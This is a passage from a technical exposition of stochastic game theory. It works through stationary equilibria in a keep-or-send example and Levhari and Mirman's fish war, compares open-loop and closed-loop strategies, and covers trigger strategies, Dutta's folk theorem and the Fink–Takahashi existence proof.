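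It also rules out equilibria in which only one player randomises. If one player always keeps or always sends, the other strictly prefers one action in its own state and so would not randomise. In a stationary equilibrium both players must randomise, and each will do so only if its two actions are worth the same.

Let p be the probability that player 1 sends in state 1, and q the probability that player 2 sends in state 2. For player 1, indifference in state 1 means that

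V₁(1) = 1 + (3/4) V₁(1) and V₁(1) = (3/4) V₁(2).

The equation for keeping gives V₁(1) = 4, and the one for sending then gives V₁(2) = 16/3. Player 2's behaviour must produce exactly this value in state 2. There, player 1 gets 3 + (3/4)(16/3) = 7 if player 2 keeps, and (3/4) × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. So

7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

For player 2, indifference in state 2 means that V₂(2) = 1 + (3/4)V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(2) = (3/4)V₂(1), so V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 gets (3/4)(16/3) = 4 if player 1 keeps, and 3 + (3/4) × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends. So

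4(1 − p) + 6p = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3.

In the only stationary equilibrium, therefore, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. The values are (4, 16/3) from state 1 and (16/3, 4) from state 2.

The one-stage games at these values have many equilibria, since an indifferent player is willing to use any probability. But only the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 reproduce the values that make the players indifferent. This is why the principle requires the continuation values to be those of the profile itself.

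Each player's probability of sending depends on the other player's payoffs. If player 1 received 1.5 instead of 1 for keeping in state 1, it would still send with probability 2/3 in the new equilibrium. Player 2 would send less often, with probability 2/9, which would make sending as good as keeping for player 1 again.

Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that the players have to randomise here. Randomising in matching pennies keeps the opponent guessing, but players in the keep-or-send game never move simultaneously. Turn-based games like this do not seem very common. When they generated random turn-based games with two to five states and two to ten actions, up to 5 per cent had no deterministic stationary equilibrium.

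The equilibrium is inefficient. If player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept, they would get 9 and 6 from state 1, instead of 4 and 16/3. From state 2, player 1 would get 12 instead of 16/3, and player 2 would get 4 either way. But that profile is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would gain by switching to sending. In the equilibrium, player 1 gets no more from state 1 than it could secure on its own by always keeping.

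The equilibrium also requires indifferent players to choose exactly the right probabilities. Player 1 loses nothing by sending half the time instead of two thirds of the time, as long as player 2 doesn't change its behaviour. But player 2 would then strictly prefer to keep, and if it did, player 1 would want to send every time. The definition guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone, which is weaker than each player having a positive reason to stay.

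### Names for the same idea

Control theorists, economists and computer scientists developed dynamic games partly in separate literatures, and they use words such as "closed-loop" differently. In control theory, the usual reference is Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder's textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (Hungerländer, 2008) adapts the textbook's definitions, which classify strategies by the information a player may use when it acts. The table compares these definitions with the terms in other fields.

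| Term | Field | What an action may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Control theory | The initial state and the stage number |
| Closed-loop, perfect state | Control theory | All states so far and the stage number |
| Memoryless, perfect state | Control theory | The initial state, the current state and the stage number |
| Feedback | Control theory | The current state and the stage number |
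| Markov | Economics | The part of the past that still matters for payoffs |
| Policy | Machine learning | Usually the current state |

Başar and Olsder let a closed-loop strategy depend on earlier states, and they call a strategy that depends only on the current state a feedback strategy. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues use "closed-loop", "feedback policy" and "policy" interchangeably for a map from the current state to an action. A stationary equilibrium is therefore a closed-loop equilibrium in their sense and a feedback equilibrium in Başar and Olsder's. Economists often say "closed-loop" to stress that players can react to each other. For example, in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) ask when the best reactions to one player's deviation are so small that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria nearly coincide.

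"Subgame perfect" describes the equilibrium rather than the information players use. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the profile would never produce. This excludes empty threats like player 2's threat to send.

A stationary profile that is an equilibrium from every starting state is automatically subgame perfect. After any history that ends in state s, the rest of the game is identical to a new game that starts in s, and the players' strategies ignore how they got there. The "stationary Markov perfect equilibrium" of the economics literature is therefore the same as a stationary equilibrium from all states. However, *Existential Theory of the Reals Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2020), a computer-science paper on turn-based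 games, defines Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium separately, so a stationary Nash equilibrium in that paper may fail after some histories. (Its term for a strategy that is both stationary and deterministic is "positional".)

Control theory has a similar distinction between two kinds of time consistency. In Hungerländer's definitions, an equilibrium is weakly time consistent if, after the players have followed it for some time, the rest of their strategies still form an equilibrium of the remaining game. It is strongly time consistent if this holds whatever the players did earlier. The equilibrium from state 1 in which player 1 keeps and player 2 sends is weakly time consistent because play stays in state 1, but it isn't strongly time consistent, because if player 1 had sent, player 2 would no longer want to send play back.

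"Markov perfect" combines subgame perfection with a restriction on strategies. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) apply it to two firms that take turns to move, where each firm's strategy may depend only on the action to which its rival is currently committed. Their 2001 paper addresses the more basic question of what counts as the state. In a stochastic game the state is part of the model, but in many other dynamic games the modeller has to decide which parts of the past the state should include.

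Maskin and Tirole group histories together when the differences between them don't matter. Suppose all the other players behave identically after two histories. If player i then ranks its own possible continuations in the same way after both, it has no reason to distinguish them either. The Markov state is the coarsest grouping for which this is true of every player. For example, suppose the keep-or-send game had extra copies of its two states, with the same payoffs and moves, to record whether player 2 had ever sent play back. Player 1 could use this record to punish player 2 with a stationary strategy, but not with a Markov strategy in Maskin and Tirole's sense, which can't depend on the record because it affects nobody's payoffs or options.

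Restricting players to Markov strategies often leaves far fewer equilibria, and it reduces the number of parameters economists have to estimate from data. Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality, and that players should treat equivalent situations equally.

Maskin and Tirole quote an objection that Ariel Rubinstein raised with an example from bargaining. Suppose player 1's stationary strategy is to demand half of a surplus, but player 1 has demanded 60 per cent in each of the first 17 rounds. Player 2 must still expect a demand of half in the next round, whereas real people would learn from what they had seen. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is describing a game in which players don't know each other's preferences, and that the appropriate version of the concept for such a game lets players update their beliefs. The reply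 seems fair, but it also means that a model with a fixed, fully known state can't represent this kind of learning.

### Equilibrium within a parametric family

When a game has infinitely many states, or too many to list a mixed action for each, researchers often give each player a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network that takes the state as input and produces an action. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues write player k's strategy as πₖ(·, wₖ), where wₖ is the list of parameters. They define a parametric closed-loop Nash equilibrium as a choice of parameters for all players such that, from every starting state, no player gains by changing its own parameters. Strategies that a player's formula can't represent don't count as deviations.

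A full equilibrium whose strategies belong to the family is also an equilibrium within it, as Bowling and Veloso note, because restricting players to the family only removes possible deviations. The converse is false. In their example, two players play rock-paper-scissors, but one of them must choose paper exactly half the time. In the restricted equilibrium, this player chooses rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/6. Its opponent chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and wins 1/6 per game on average. This is not a full equilibrium, because without the restriction the losing player could do better by choosing paper less often.

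Valcarcel Macua and colleagues suggest that a parametric equilibrium is, loosely speaking, a projection of some full equilibrium onto the family. They expect it to approximate the performance of a full equilibrium arbitrarily closely if the family is expressive enough. But a parametric equilibrium need not be the allowed profile nearest to a full equilibrium. In the keep-or-send game, suppose player 2 can't send with a probability above 1/3. In the allowed profile nearest to the full equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. This isn't an equilibrium, because player 1 would strictly prefer to send. In the only restricted equilibrium, player 1 always sends and player 2 sends with probability 1/3. From state 1, players 1 and 2 then get 4.8 and 6.4, more than the 4 and 16/3 they get when player 2 is unrestricted.

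Suppose each player's family contains a strategy whose payoff is within ε of the best payoff available from any strategy, given the other players' strategies in the parametric equilibrium. Then no player can gain more than ε by leaving the family, so the parametric equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the full game. But it need not be close to an exact equilibrium. Suppose only player 1 acts, and action A gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0, while action B gives them 0.99 and 100. Then B is a 0.01-equilibrium, but the only exact equilibrium is A.

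Sometimes the family contains exact best replies. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues discuss Levhari and Mirman's "great fish war", in which N countries fish from one stock. A stock of x fish grows to (x − total catch)^α by the next stage, with α between 0 and 1, and each country's stage payoff is the logarithm of its catch. If every other country catches a fixed fraction of the stock, the best reply among all strategies is also to catch a fixed fraction. The equilibrium within this family, where each country takes

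w = (1 − αγ)/(αγ + N(1 − αγ)),

is therefore an equilibrium of the full game. With two countries and αγ = 1/2, each takes a third of the stock at every stage.

A restricted family may also contain no equilibrium, as with the deterministic strategies in the keep-or-send game. Allowing mixtures can ensure that one exists. Bowling and Veloso show that it does in games with a single state if the family is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members.

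With several states, convex strategy sets don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. In Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, each player has to use the same action probabilities in every state. One player's choice of left or right largely determines which state comes next, and the two then play a zero-sum game there. When the opponent mixes evenly, this player does equally well by always choosing left or always choosing right. Mixing is worse, because the player will sometimes go left and then play the action that suits the right-hand state. Whatever the opponent does, this player's only best replies are deterministic, and no deterministic profile is an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso prove that an equilibrium exists in a discounted game if players can adjust their probabilities in each state independently, within a convex set. Neural networks typically don't allow this, because changing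 one parameter affects behaviour in many states.

Equilibrium from every starting state is also harder to achieve when players are restricted to a family of policies. For example, a lone player might have to use the same action probabilities in two states, each of which lasts forever. Left gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and right gives the reverse. Always choosing left is best from the first state and always choosing right is best from the second, so no policy the player can use is optimal from both. Bowling and Veloso therefore fix the starting state when they study restricted players, whereas Valcarcel Macua and colleagues' definition still requires equilibrium from every starting state.

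### Constraints that link the players' choices

So far, each player's available actions have depended only on the state. In many engineering problems, they also depend on what the other players do, for example when several users share a transmission line with limited capacity. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues write these coupled constraints as g(s, a) ≤ 0, which must hold at every stage. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy that satisfies the constraints while the others' strategies stay fixed.

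Coupled constraints can produce many equilibria. Suppose two boats may catch at most 10 tonnes a year between them, and each earns 1 per tonne. If one catches 7 and the other 3, neither can catch more without breaking the limit, and either would earn less by catching less. The same is true of 5 and 5, 10 and 0, and every other division of the full quota, so each of these divisions is an equilibrium.

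Valcarcel Macua and colleagues' definition also rules out some deviations that a player could physically make. Suppose the limit is instead the amount of fish in the sea, and one boat's rule is to catch 3 tonnes every year. If the other boat took the entire stock this year, the first boat couldn't follow its rule next year. The definition therefore excludes that deviation, although nothing physically prevents it. One has to assume either that someone enforces the constraints or that the players regard them as binding.

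Other constraints apply to totals over the whole course of play. In *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) study players who minimise one expected discounted cost while keeping their other expected discounted costs within fixed bounds. For example, a firm might minimise its expenses subject to a limit on its expected pollution, and that pollution may also depend on what other firms do. To leave each player some choice, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak assume a Slater condition, which says that whatever stationary strategies the others use, each player has a strategy that keeps all its constrained costs strictly below their bounds.

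This problem depends on the starting distribution. If play is equally likely to start in state A or state B, and expected pollution may not exceed 1, a firm can pollute 2 when play starts in A and 0 when it starts in B. If play were certain to start in A, the same behaviour would break the limit. An equilibrium for one starting distribution therefore need not be an equilibrium for another, even if both give every state a positive probability.

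The one-shot deviation principle no longer works either, because polluting more in one state leaves less of the allowance for the others. But a player still can't gain from memory when the opponents' strategies are stationary. For a given starting distribution, every history-dependent strategy has a stationary counterpart with the same expected discounted costs. In each state, the counterpart chooses actions in the same proportions as the original strategy, with later visits discounted. Accordingly, *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) shows that one class of constrained two-player games has stationary equilibria that also withstand history-dependent deviations.

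## Strategies that depend on time, on the state or on the whole past

In a stationary equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone to any other strategy. But the same game can have other Nash equilibria, in which players commit at the start to a schedule of actions or respond to the whole past. These equilibria can lead to very different outcomes. Players do better in some games if they ignore the state, and in others if they respond to the past as well as the state.

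### Fixed plans

An open-loop strategy fixes a player's actions in advance as a function of time alone. A lone player in a deterministic environment loses nothing by planning this way, because it can work out every future state before it starts. In a random environment, a fixed plan can do worse than a strategy that responds to what the player observes. If a coin toss at each stage decides whether left or right gives a reward of 1, a player who sees the coin before choosing receives 1 per stage, while a player with a fixed plan receives 1/2 on average.

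In an open-loop equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to the others' plans. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) points out that in a deterministic game it remains an equilibrium even if players may deviate to strategies that use the state or the past. The others have already fixed their actions at every date, so a deviating player faces a deterministic problem and learns nothing from observing the state that it couldn't have calculated.

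Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria generally differ even when there is no randomness, because opponents respond differently to a deviation. When a player deviates, the state changes. Closed-loop opponents see the new state and adjust their actions, and the deviating player has to allow for this reaction. Open-loop opponents carry on as planned. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues picture an open-loop equilibrium as a set of paths of states and actions, and a closed-loop equilibrium as a set of trees, with branches for what would happen after a deviation.

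In the keep-or-send game, an open-loop plan lists "keep" or "send" for every stage, and the entry matters only if play is then in the player's own state. Suppose play starts in state 1, player 1 plans to send at stage 1 and keep at every later stage, and player 2 plans always to keep. Player 1 gets 9, the most it can get, and player 2 gets 6. If player 2 sent play back, it would stay in state 1 forever because player 1 plans to keep, and player 2 would earn nothing more. These plans therefore form an open-loop equilibrium, which gives both players more than the stationary equilibrium does from state 1.

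It works only because player 1 can't revise its plan. If player 2 did send play back, player 1 would immediately want to send again, since player 2 plans to keep from then on. Fixed plans can also lead to a bad outcome. If player 1 plans to always keep and player 2 plans to always send, neither gains by changing its plan, and the payoffs from state 1 are 4 and 0.

### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman's 1980 fish war shows how much the reaction to a deviation can matter. As before, N countries share a stock of x fish, each earns the logarithm of its catch, and y uncaught fish become y^α by the next stage.

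Suppose every country always catches a fixed fraction of the stock. The logarithm of the stock t stages later is then αᵗ log x plus a constant, so a country's discounted payoff is

V(x) = (1 + αγ + (αγ)² + …) log x + B = log x/(1 − αγ) + B,

where B doesn't depend on x. Now let R be the number of fish that the other countries leave at the current stage. A country that catches c of them gets

log c + αγ log(R − c)/(1 − αγ) + γB.

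Setting the derivative to zero gives c = (1 − αγ)R. The country therefore saves the share αγ of whatever the others leave.

A single manager who maximised the sum of the countries' payoffs would divide each catch equally and face the same problem with R = x. Under joint management, the countries therefore save the share αγ of the whole stock. In the symmetric closed-loop equilibrium each country catches a share w, so R = (1 − (N − 1)w)x, and w must satisfy

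w = (1 − αγ)(1 − (N − 1)w).

The solution is w = (1 − αγ)/(N − (N − 1)αγ), the same share that Valcarcel Macua and colleagues obtain. The share of the stock that survives is

1 − Nw = αγ/(N − (N − 1)αγ).

The table shows the results for αγ = 0.8.

| Countries | Catch per country, joint management | Catch per country, closed-loop | Stock saved, joint management | Stock saved, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
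| 2 | 10% | 16.7% | 80% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 2% | 7.1% | 80% | 28.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 80% | 3.8% |

Compared with joint management, the countries take larger shares of a smaller stock. With α = 5/6 and γ = 0.96, and with the stock measured so that it would settle at 1 without fishing, two countries end up with a stock of 0.13 instead of 0.33. Each then catches 0.022 per stage instead of 0.033. Over the whole course of play, moving to joint management would be worth as much to each country as making all its catches 24 per cent larger. With ten countries, it would be worth as much as multiplying every catch by 17.

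Now suppose that the countries commit to fixed quantities for every future date. Consider a country that catches slightly less at one stage, and catches all the extra fish at the next. Per unit of fish, it loses 1/c now. The next stock is larger by αy^(α−1). The other countries' next catches don't change, so the country can take the whole increase and leave all later stocks as they were. If c′ is its next catch, its plan can be optimal only if

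1/c = αγ y^(α−1)/c′.

In a symmetric equilibrium where each country catches a constant share of the stock, c′ = c y^α/x, and substituting this gives y = αγx. The countries therefore save the same share as under joint management, however many of them there are. Because the logarithm and the growth function are both concave, no country gains from a larger change of plan either.

In the closed-loop equilibrium, the other countries catch the share (N − 1)w of any extra fish. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore smaller by the factor 1 − (N − 1)w. With ten countries and αγ = 0.8, the others take 64 per cent of whatever one country saves for the next stage, so saving is much less attractive. (In many games with more and more players, open-loop and closed-loop equilibria draw together, but here they draw further apart.)

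Amir and Nannerup proved for two countries that the open-loop equilibrium matches the efficient symmetric outcome. When αγ = 0.8, the equilibrium catches are the same as if each country took 10 per cent of the current stock. But if country 2 followed a rule of catching 10 per cent of the current stock, country 1's best reply would be to catch 18 per cent, since it would save only 80 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent. Catching 10 per cent is a best reply only if country 2's future catches are tonnages fixed in advance.

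The difference can decide whether a stock survives. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows in proportion to what the countries leave, so that y uncaught fish become ay, with a greater than 1. Two countries save the share γ under open-loop strategies and γ/(2 − γ) under closed-loop strategies. With γ = 0.9 and a = 1.15, the stock grows by 3.5 per cent per stage in the first case and shrinks by about 6 per cent in the second. (In the paper, the two growth factors appear the wrong way round.)

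Amir and Nannerup stress that fixed plans are efficient here because the countries affect each other only through the stock. If the countries also sold their fish in one market, each catch would lower the price for everybody, and fixed plans wouldn't prevent that inefficiency. Amir and Nannerup add that neither kind of strategy is better in general, since each gives the players higher equilibrium payoffs in some examples.

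### Whether fixed plans stay feasible

If one country overfishes, another's planned catch may become impossible. The generalised Nash equilibrium of the previous section excludes such deviations. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) takes this approach to a class of games with shared limits, and derives conditions that are necessary for an open-loop equilibrium and, under further assumptions, sufficient.

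Another option is to let the deviation happen and give each country whatever it can still catch. In the fish war, this leads to the same equilibrium. If one country leaves too few fish for the other's plan, the other takes what it can and the stock dies out. The first country then catches nothing at later stages, and its payoff, the logarithm of its catch, is minus infinity. So no country gains by making another's plan impossible. If the payoff were instead the square root of the catch, for example, catching nothing would be a finite loss, and a country might gain by taking everything at once.

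Even a feasible plan may no longer be sensible after a deviation. If the stock is half as large as expected, catches planned at 10 per cent of the stock each become 20 per cent each, and the countries would want to recalculate. Amir and Nannerup call the open-loop equilibrium of the fish war subgame perfect, but this property holds only while everyone follows the plan. In Hungerländer's terms, the equilibrium is weakly but not strongly time consistent.

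Amir and Nannerup nevertheless suggest a practical use for fixed plans. A regulator could ask each fishing firm to submit its catches for several years ahead, then hold all of them to what they submitted. Amir and Nannerup argue that no firm would gain by cheating alone, whereas a firm with an ordinary quota often wants to exceed it. In their model, however, efficient quotas would be equally safe from cheating if the regulator fixed them in tonnes for every future date, because they would equal the firms' equilibrium plans. The incentive to cheat therefore depends on whether future catches respond to the stock. Real regulators usually do revise quotas after new stock estimates, and in an uncertain environment they have good reason to. Amir and Nannerup accept that their proposal applies only where uncertainty plays no role.

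### Games with only one kind of equilibrium

Other games may have an equilibrium in open-loop plans but none in closed-loop strategies, or the reverse. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2018) gives an example of each. Its games run in continuous time for a limited period, the state responds linearly to the players' controls, and the costs are quadratic. An open-loop plan in these games may depend on the random shocks, but it doesn't react to the other player's deviations.

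In the first example, both players minimise the expected value of X² at time 1, where X is the state. The sum of their controls pushes X up or down, and any difference between the controls adds noise. If they follow identical plans, there is no noise, and they can steer X from its known starting point to exactly zero. The expected value of X² is then as low as it can be, so neither player gains by deviating.

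In Sun and Yong's closed-loop strategies, each control is a linear function of X. Whatever control u₂ player 2 uses, player 1's best control is u₂ − X, because the stronger push outweighs the little noise it adds. By the same argument, player 2's best control is u₁ − X. The two conditions contradict each other unless X is zero, so there is no closed-loop equilibrium. A joint maximiser would be an equilibrium, since the players have identical payoffs, but none exists among these strategies, because pushing harder in proportion to X always brings X closer to zero without reaching it.

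In the second example, player 1 wants X to be near zero at the end but incurs a penalty for pushing it there. Player 2 wants X to be far from zero throughout but incurs a penalty for adding noise. In the closed-loop equilibrium, player 1 keeps pushing X back towards zero, so the benefit of noise doesn't justify the penalty and player 2 adds none. If player 1 instead follows a fixed plan, it can't correct for the noise. Over a period of length 1, constant noise of size λ then gives player 2 a penalty of λ², but it also adds λ² to the expected final value of X² and gives player 2 another λ²/2 along the way. Player 2's net gain of λ²/2 grows without limit as λ increases, so no open-loop equilibrium exists.

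Both examples depend on unbounded controls. In a finite discounted game, a stationary equilibrium always exists.

Sun and Yong also give a game with both kinds of equilibrium, in which two players share the work of pushing X towards zero and each is penalised for its own effort. One unit of time before the end, each player's push is 0.61 times X in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.44 times X in the closed-loop one. With closed-loop strategies, if one player does less, X stays further from zero and the other player responds by doing more. As in the fish war, this tempts each player to leave the work to the other.

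Sun and Yong prove that when their games are zero-sum, the two kinds of equilibrium produce the same behaviour whenever both exist. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) contrasts two known results for games in discrete time. In games that are not zero-sum, the state often follows very different paths under open-loop and feedback equilibria. In a zero-sum game, an open-loop equilibrium generates the same path as the feedback equilibrium if the feedback equilibrium is unique in a strong sense.

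Open-loop and closed-loop strategies lead to equal depletion rates in the model of *Optimal Policies for Environmental Assets under Spatial Heterogeneity and Global Awareness* (Augeraud, Ghilli and colleagues, 2025), once its open-loop calculation is corrected. In this model, each region uses up a local environmental asset and also cares about the average across all regions. The paper concludes that regions with open-loop strategies deplete their assets faster, but its open-loop calculation leaves out each region's own contribution to that average, which its closed-loop calculation includes. The corrected rates are equal because, in the closed-loop equilibrium, every region uses up a constant percentage of its own asset whatever happens elsewhere, so no region reacts to another's deviation.

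Economists widely used open-loop strategies in early work on dynamic games, largely because they are easier to analyse. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) explains that, in games with linear transitions and quadratic costs, finding an open-loop equilibrium means solving one optimisation problem per player, each taking the others' plans as given, whereas finding a feedback equilibrium means solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one for each stage. Amir and Nannerup report that economists have since moved towards closed-loop strategies, because players can rarely commit to a complete plan for the indefinite future.

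### Cooperation through memory

Players who remember the past can make their behaviour depend on whether others have kept an agreement. With a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until somebody breaks the agreement and then switches to a punishment. The punishment must itself be an equilibrium, or the players wouldn't want to carry it out.

In the keep-or-send game, let player 1 send and player 2 keep, and let both switch permanently to the stationary equilibrium if player 2 ever sends. In state 2, player 2 gets 4 by always keeping. If it sends, it gets 0 at that stage and then the stationary equilibrium's value from state 1, which is 16/3. Discounted by one stage, this is (3/4) × 16/3 = 4, so player 2 gains nothing by sending. Player 1 gets 9 by sending from state 1 and only 7.75 by waiting a stage, so it doesn't want to deviate either. After the switch, both players follow a stationary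 equilibrium. The profile is therefore subgame perfect, and from state 1 it gives the players 9 and 6, compared with 4 and 16/3 in the stationary equilibrium.

Player 2 is indifferent because the probabilities in the stationary equilibrium make keeping and sending equally good for player 2 in state 2, and because always keeping is worth the same before the switch as after it.

A shorter punishment works better. Suppose that after player 2 sends play back, player 1 keeps for one stage, and then the players return to the agreement. Sending is worth (3/4) × (3/4) × 6 = 3.375 to player 2, strictly less than 4. Player 1 would rather send at once than wait for that stage, so suppose also that both players switch to the stationary equilibrium if it sends early. Waiting is then worth 7.75 to player 1, while sending early is worth only (3/4) × 16/3 = 4. Both players now strictly prefer to follow the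 agreement, and they lose a single stage of cooperation if player 2 makes one mistake.

For the fish war, Amir and Nannerup review an analysis by Jonathan Cave, published in 1987, of what two countries can achieve if they threaten to return to the closed-loop equilibrium for ever. A country that breaks the agreement gains from one large catch and then suffers from permanent overfishing. Comparing the two effects shows that the threat can sustain the efficient outcome exactly when

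γ log(2 − αγ) − γ(1 − α) log 2 − (1 − γ) log(1 + αγ) ≥ 0.

(Amir and Nannerup mistakenly print log(1 − αγ) in the last term.) With α = 5/6, the condition holds when γ is above about 0.52. Less patient countries can't sustain the efficient outcome with this threat, but they may still be able to agree on catches between the efficient and closed-loop levels.

Amir and Nannerup conclude that efficiency in the fish war is U-shaped in the players' information: it is highest with fixed plans, lowest when countries see only the current stock, and possibly as high again when they remember everything. The last case describes the best that countries with memory can do. They may fail to cooperate and do worse, because the closed-loop equilibrium remains an equilibrium when they have memory.

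### The folk theorem for stochastic games

The folk theorem describes how much threats can achieve in an ordinary game that the same players repeat forever. Sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Prajit Dutta extended the result to stochastic games in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995).

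Dutta's theorem concerns finite games in which everyone sees the state and all past actions. Payoffs are averages per stage, so one multiplies discounted totals by 1 − γ. There are three conditions:

- The set of feasible long-run average payoffs is the same from every starting state.
- Each player's long-run minmax payoff is the same from every starting state.
- With n players, the feasible set has dimension n, so that it is possible to change one player's payoff without changing the others'.

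For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs as close to these as one likes if γ is close enough to 1.

The proof has to make punishments credible, because holding a player to its minmax payoff may lower the others' payoffs too. They therefore punish only for a limited time and then move to a path that rewards those who took part in the punishment. The dimension condition lets them be rewarded without also rewarding the player who deviated. In a stochastic game, a deviation may also move play to a state that permanently favours the deviator. The first two conditions rule out such a permanent advantage, because the same long-run payoffs and the same punishments are available from every state. Getting back to the right states takes time, but the delay hardly matters to very patient players.

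The second condition fails in the keep-or-send game. From state 1, player 1 can hold player 2 to an average of 0 by always keeping, but from state 2, player 2 can secure 1 per stage by keeping. Dutta's theorem therefore doesn't apply, although threats sustain cooperation in this game even at γ = 3/4. A fishery in which one boat can wipe out the stock fails the first condition, because no boat can earn anything once the fish are gone.

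*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Johannes Hörner, Takuo Sugaya, Satoru Takahashi and Nicolas Vieille, 2011) extended the folk theorem to players who don't see each other's actions but do see the state and a public signal that depends partly on chance, such as a market price. The theorem again requires that the long-run possibilities not depend on the starting state. The observations must also be informative enough to reveal a deviation statistically and to distinguish one player's deviation from another's, so that the players know whom to punish.

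### Should strategies depend only on the current state?

The folk theorem predicts very little, because almost any outcome that gives every player more than the minmax payoff can be an equilibrium when players are patient. That includes cooperation, but also quite wasteful outcomes. This is a large part of Maskin and Tirole's case for strategies that use only the current state. An economist can't predict how a tax or a new technology will affect an industry if the model allows almost any outcome both before and after the change. In the fish war, by contrast, the linear closed-loop equilibrium gives one formula that shows how the catch depends on patience, growth and the number of countries.

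Maskin and Tirole also argue that past events should not affect play once they no longer affect anyone's payoffs or options, and that minor causes should have minor effects. Under a permanent trigger strategy, a single small breach long ago can still determine everything the players do today. Maskin and Tirole consider this implausible in many applications, and a strategy that uses only the current state avoids it.

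The main objection to restricting players to stationary strategies is that it excludes cooperation that people do sustain with threats. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The game has only one state, so a stationary player must behave the same way at every stage, and the only stationary equilibrium is to always defect. If the players instead threaten to defect forever after any defection, they can sustain cooperation whenever the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. This requires no change in payoffs or physical conditions, only that the players remember what happened.

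Amir and Nannerup mention OPEC as a real case of this kind. No higher authority enforces its members' oil quotas, so OPEC relies on threats. When some members exceeded their quotas for long enough, others, such as Saudi Arabia, sometimes raised output until there was a glut. A model that allowed members to react only to current oil reserves would leave out these threats, which are the reason members limit production at all.

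Strategies that depend only on the current state can sometimes respond to a breach of an agreement, because players can infer the breach from the state. Amir and Nannerup say that seeing only the current stock isn't enough for agreements backed by threats, which is true of strategies in which every country catches a fixed share. But in a fishery without random shocks, an unexpectedly low stock shows that someone has overfished, and countries could in principle respond by fishing much harder. With more than two countries, they wouldn't know who was responsible, and with random shocks, they couldn't be sure that anyone was. A firm in Maskin and Tirole's two-firm model can likewise respond to its rival's last move, which is part of the current state.

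A threat based on memory can fail if both players would gain by abandoning it. Once player 2 has sent play back in the keep-or-send game, permanent punishment gives the players 4 and 16/3, while returning to their agreement would give them 9 and 6. If they can talk, player 2 may expect player 1 to forgive the deviation, and then the threat no longer deters player 2. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude such threats, since it rules out only profitable deviations by one player at a time, and forgiveness requires both players to change their behaviour together.

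## Why an equilibrium exists when states are finite or countable

The players in the keep-or-send game can threaten permanent punishment because they have a stationary equilibrium to switch to. Every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one such equilibrium. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved this in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal. Takahashi, whose paper reached the journal four months after Fink's, cites Fink's paper and describes the two proofs as closely related, although Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, describes their work as independent.

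### What Fink and Takahashi assumed

Fink's theorem covers finite games in which players may have different discount factors. The proof is almost the same as for a common discount factor, because no player's payoff depends on another player's discount factor.

Takahashi also assumes finitely many players and states, but allows infinitely many actions under three conditions:

- In each state, each player's set of actions is compact. For a set of numbers, this means that it is bounded and contains its endpoints, like all catches from 0 to 10 tonnes.
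- Payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous in the players' actions, so a tiny change in a catch has only a tiny effect on them.
- Whatever the players do, the game stops after each stage with at least some fixed positive probability.

The stopping probability replaces discounting, as in Shapley's model. Finite action sets satisfy the first two conditions, so Takahashi's theorem covers the finite game with a common discount factor γ. Takahashi allows only stationary strategies, but the equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players can also use history-dependent strategies, since memory doesn't help against stationary opponents.

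### The proof for finite games

The proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. Let X be a nonempty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let Φ assign to each point x of X a subset Φ(x) of X. If every Φ(x) is nonempty and convex, and Φ has a closed graph, then some point x belongs to Φ(x). The graph is closed if, whenever x⁽ᵏ⁾ approaches x, y⁽ᵏ⁾ approaches y, and each y⁽ᵏ⁾ belongs to Φ(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y belongs to Φ(x).

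Here X is the set of stationary profiles. Φ(x) contains the profiles y in which each player's strategy yᵢ is optimal against the others' strategies x₋ᵢ, from every starting state.

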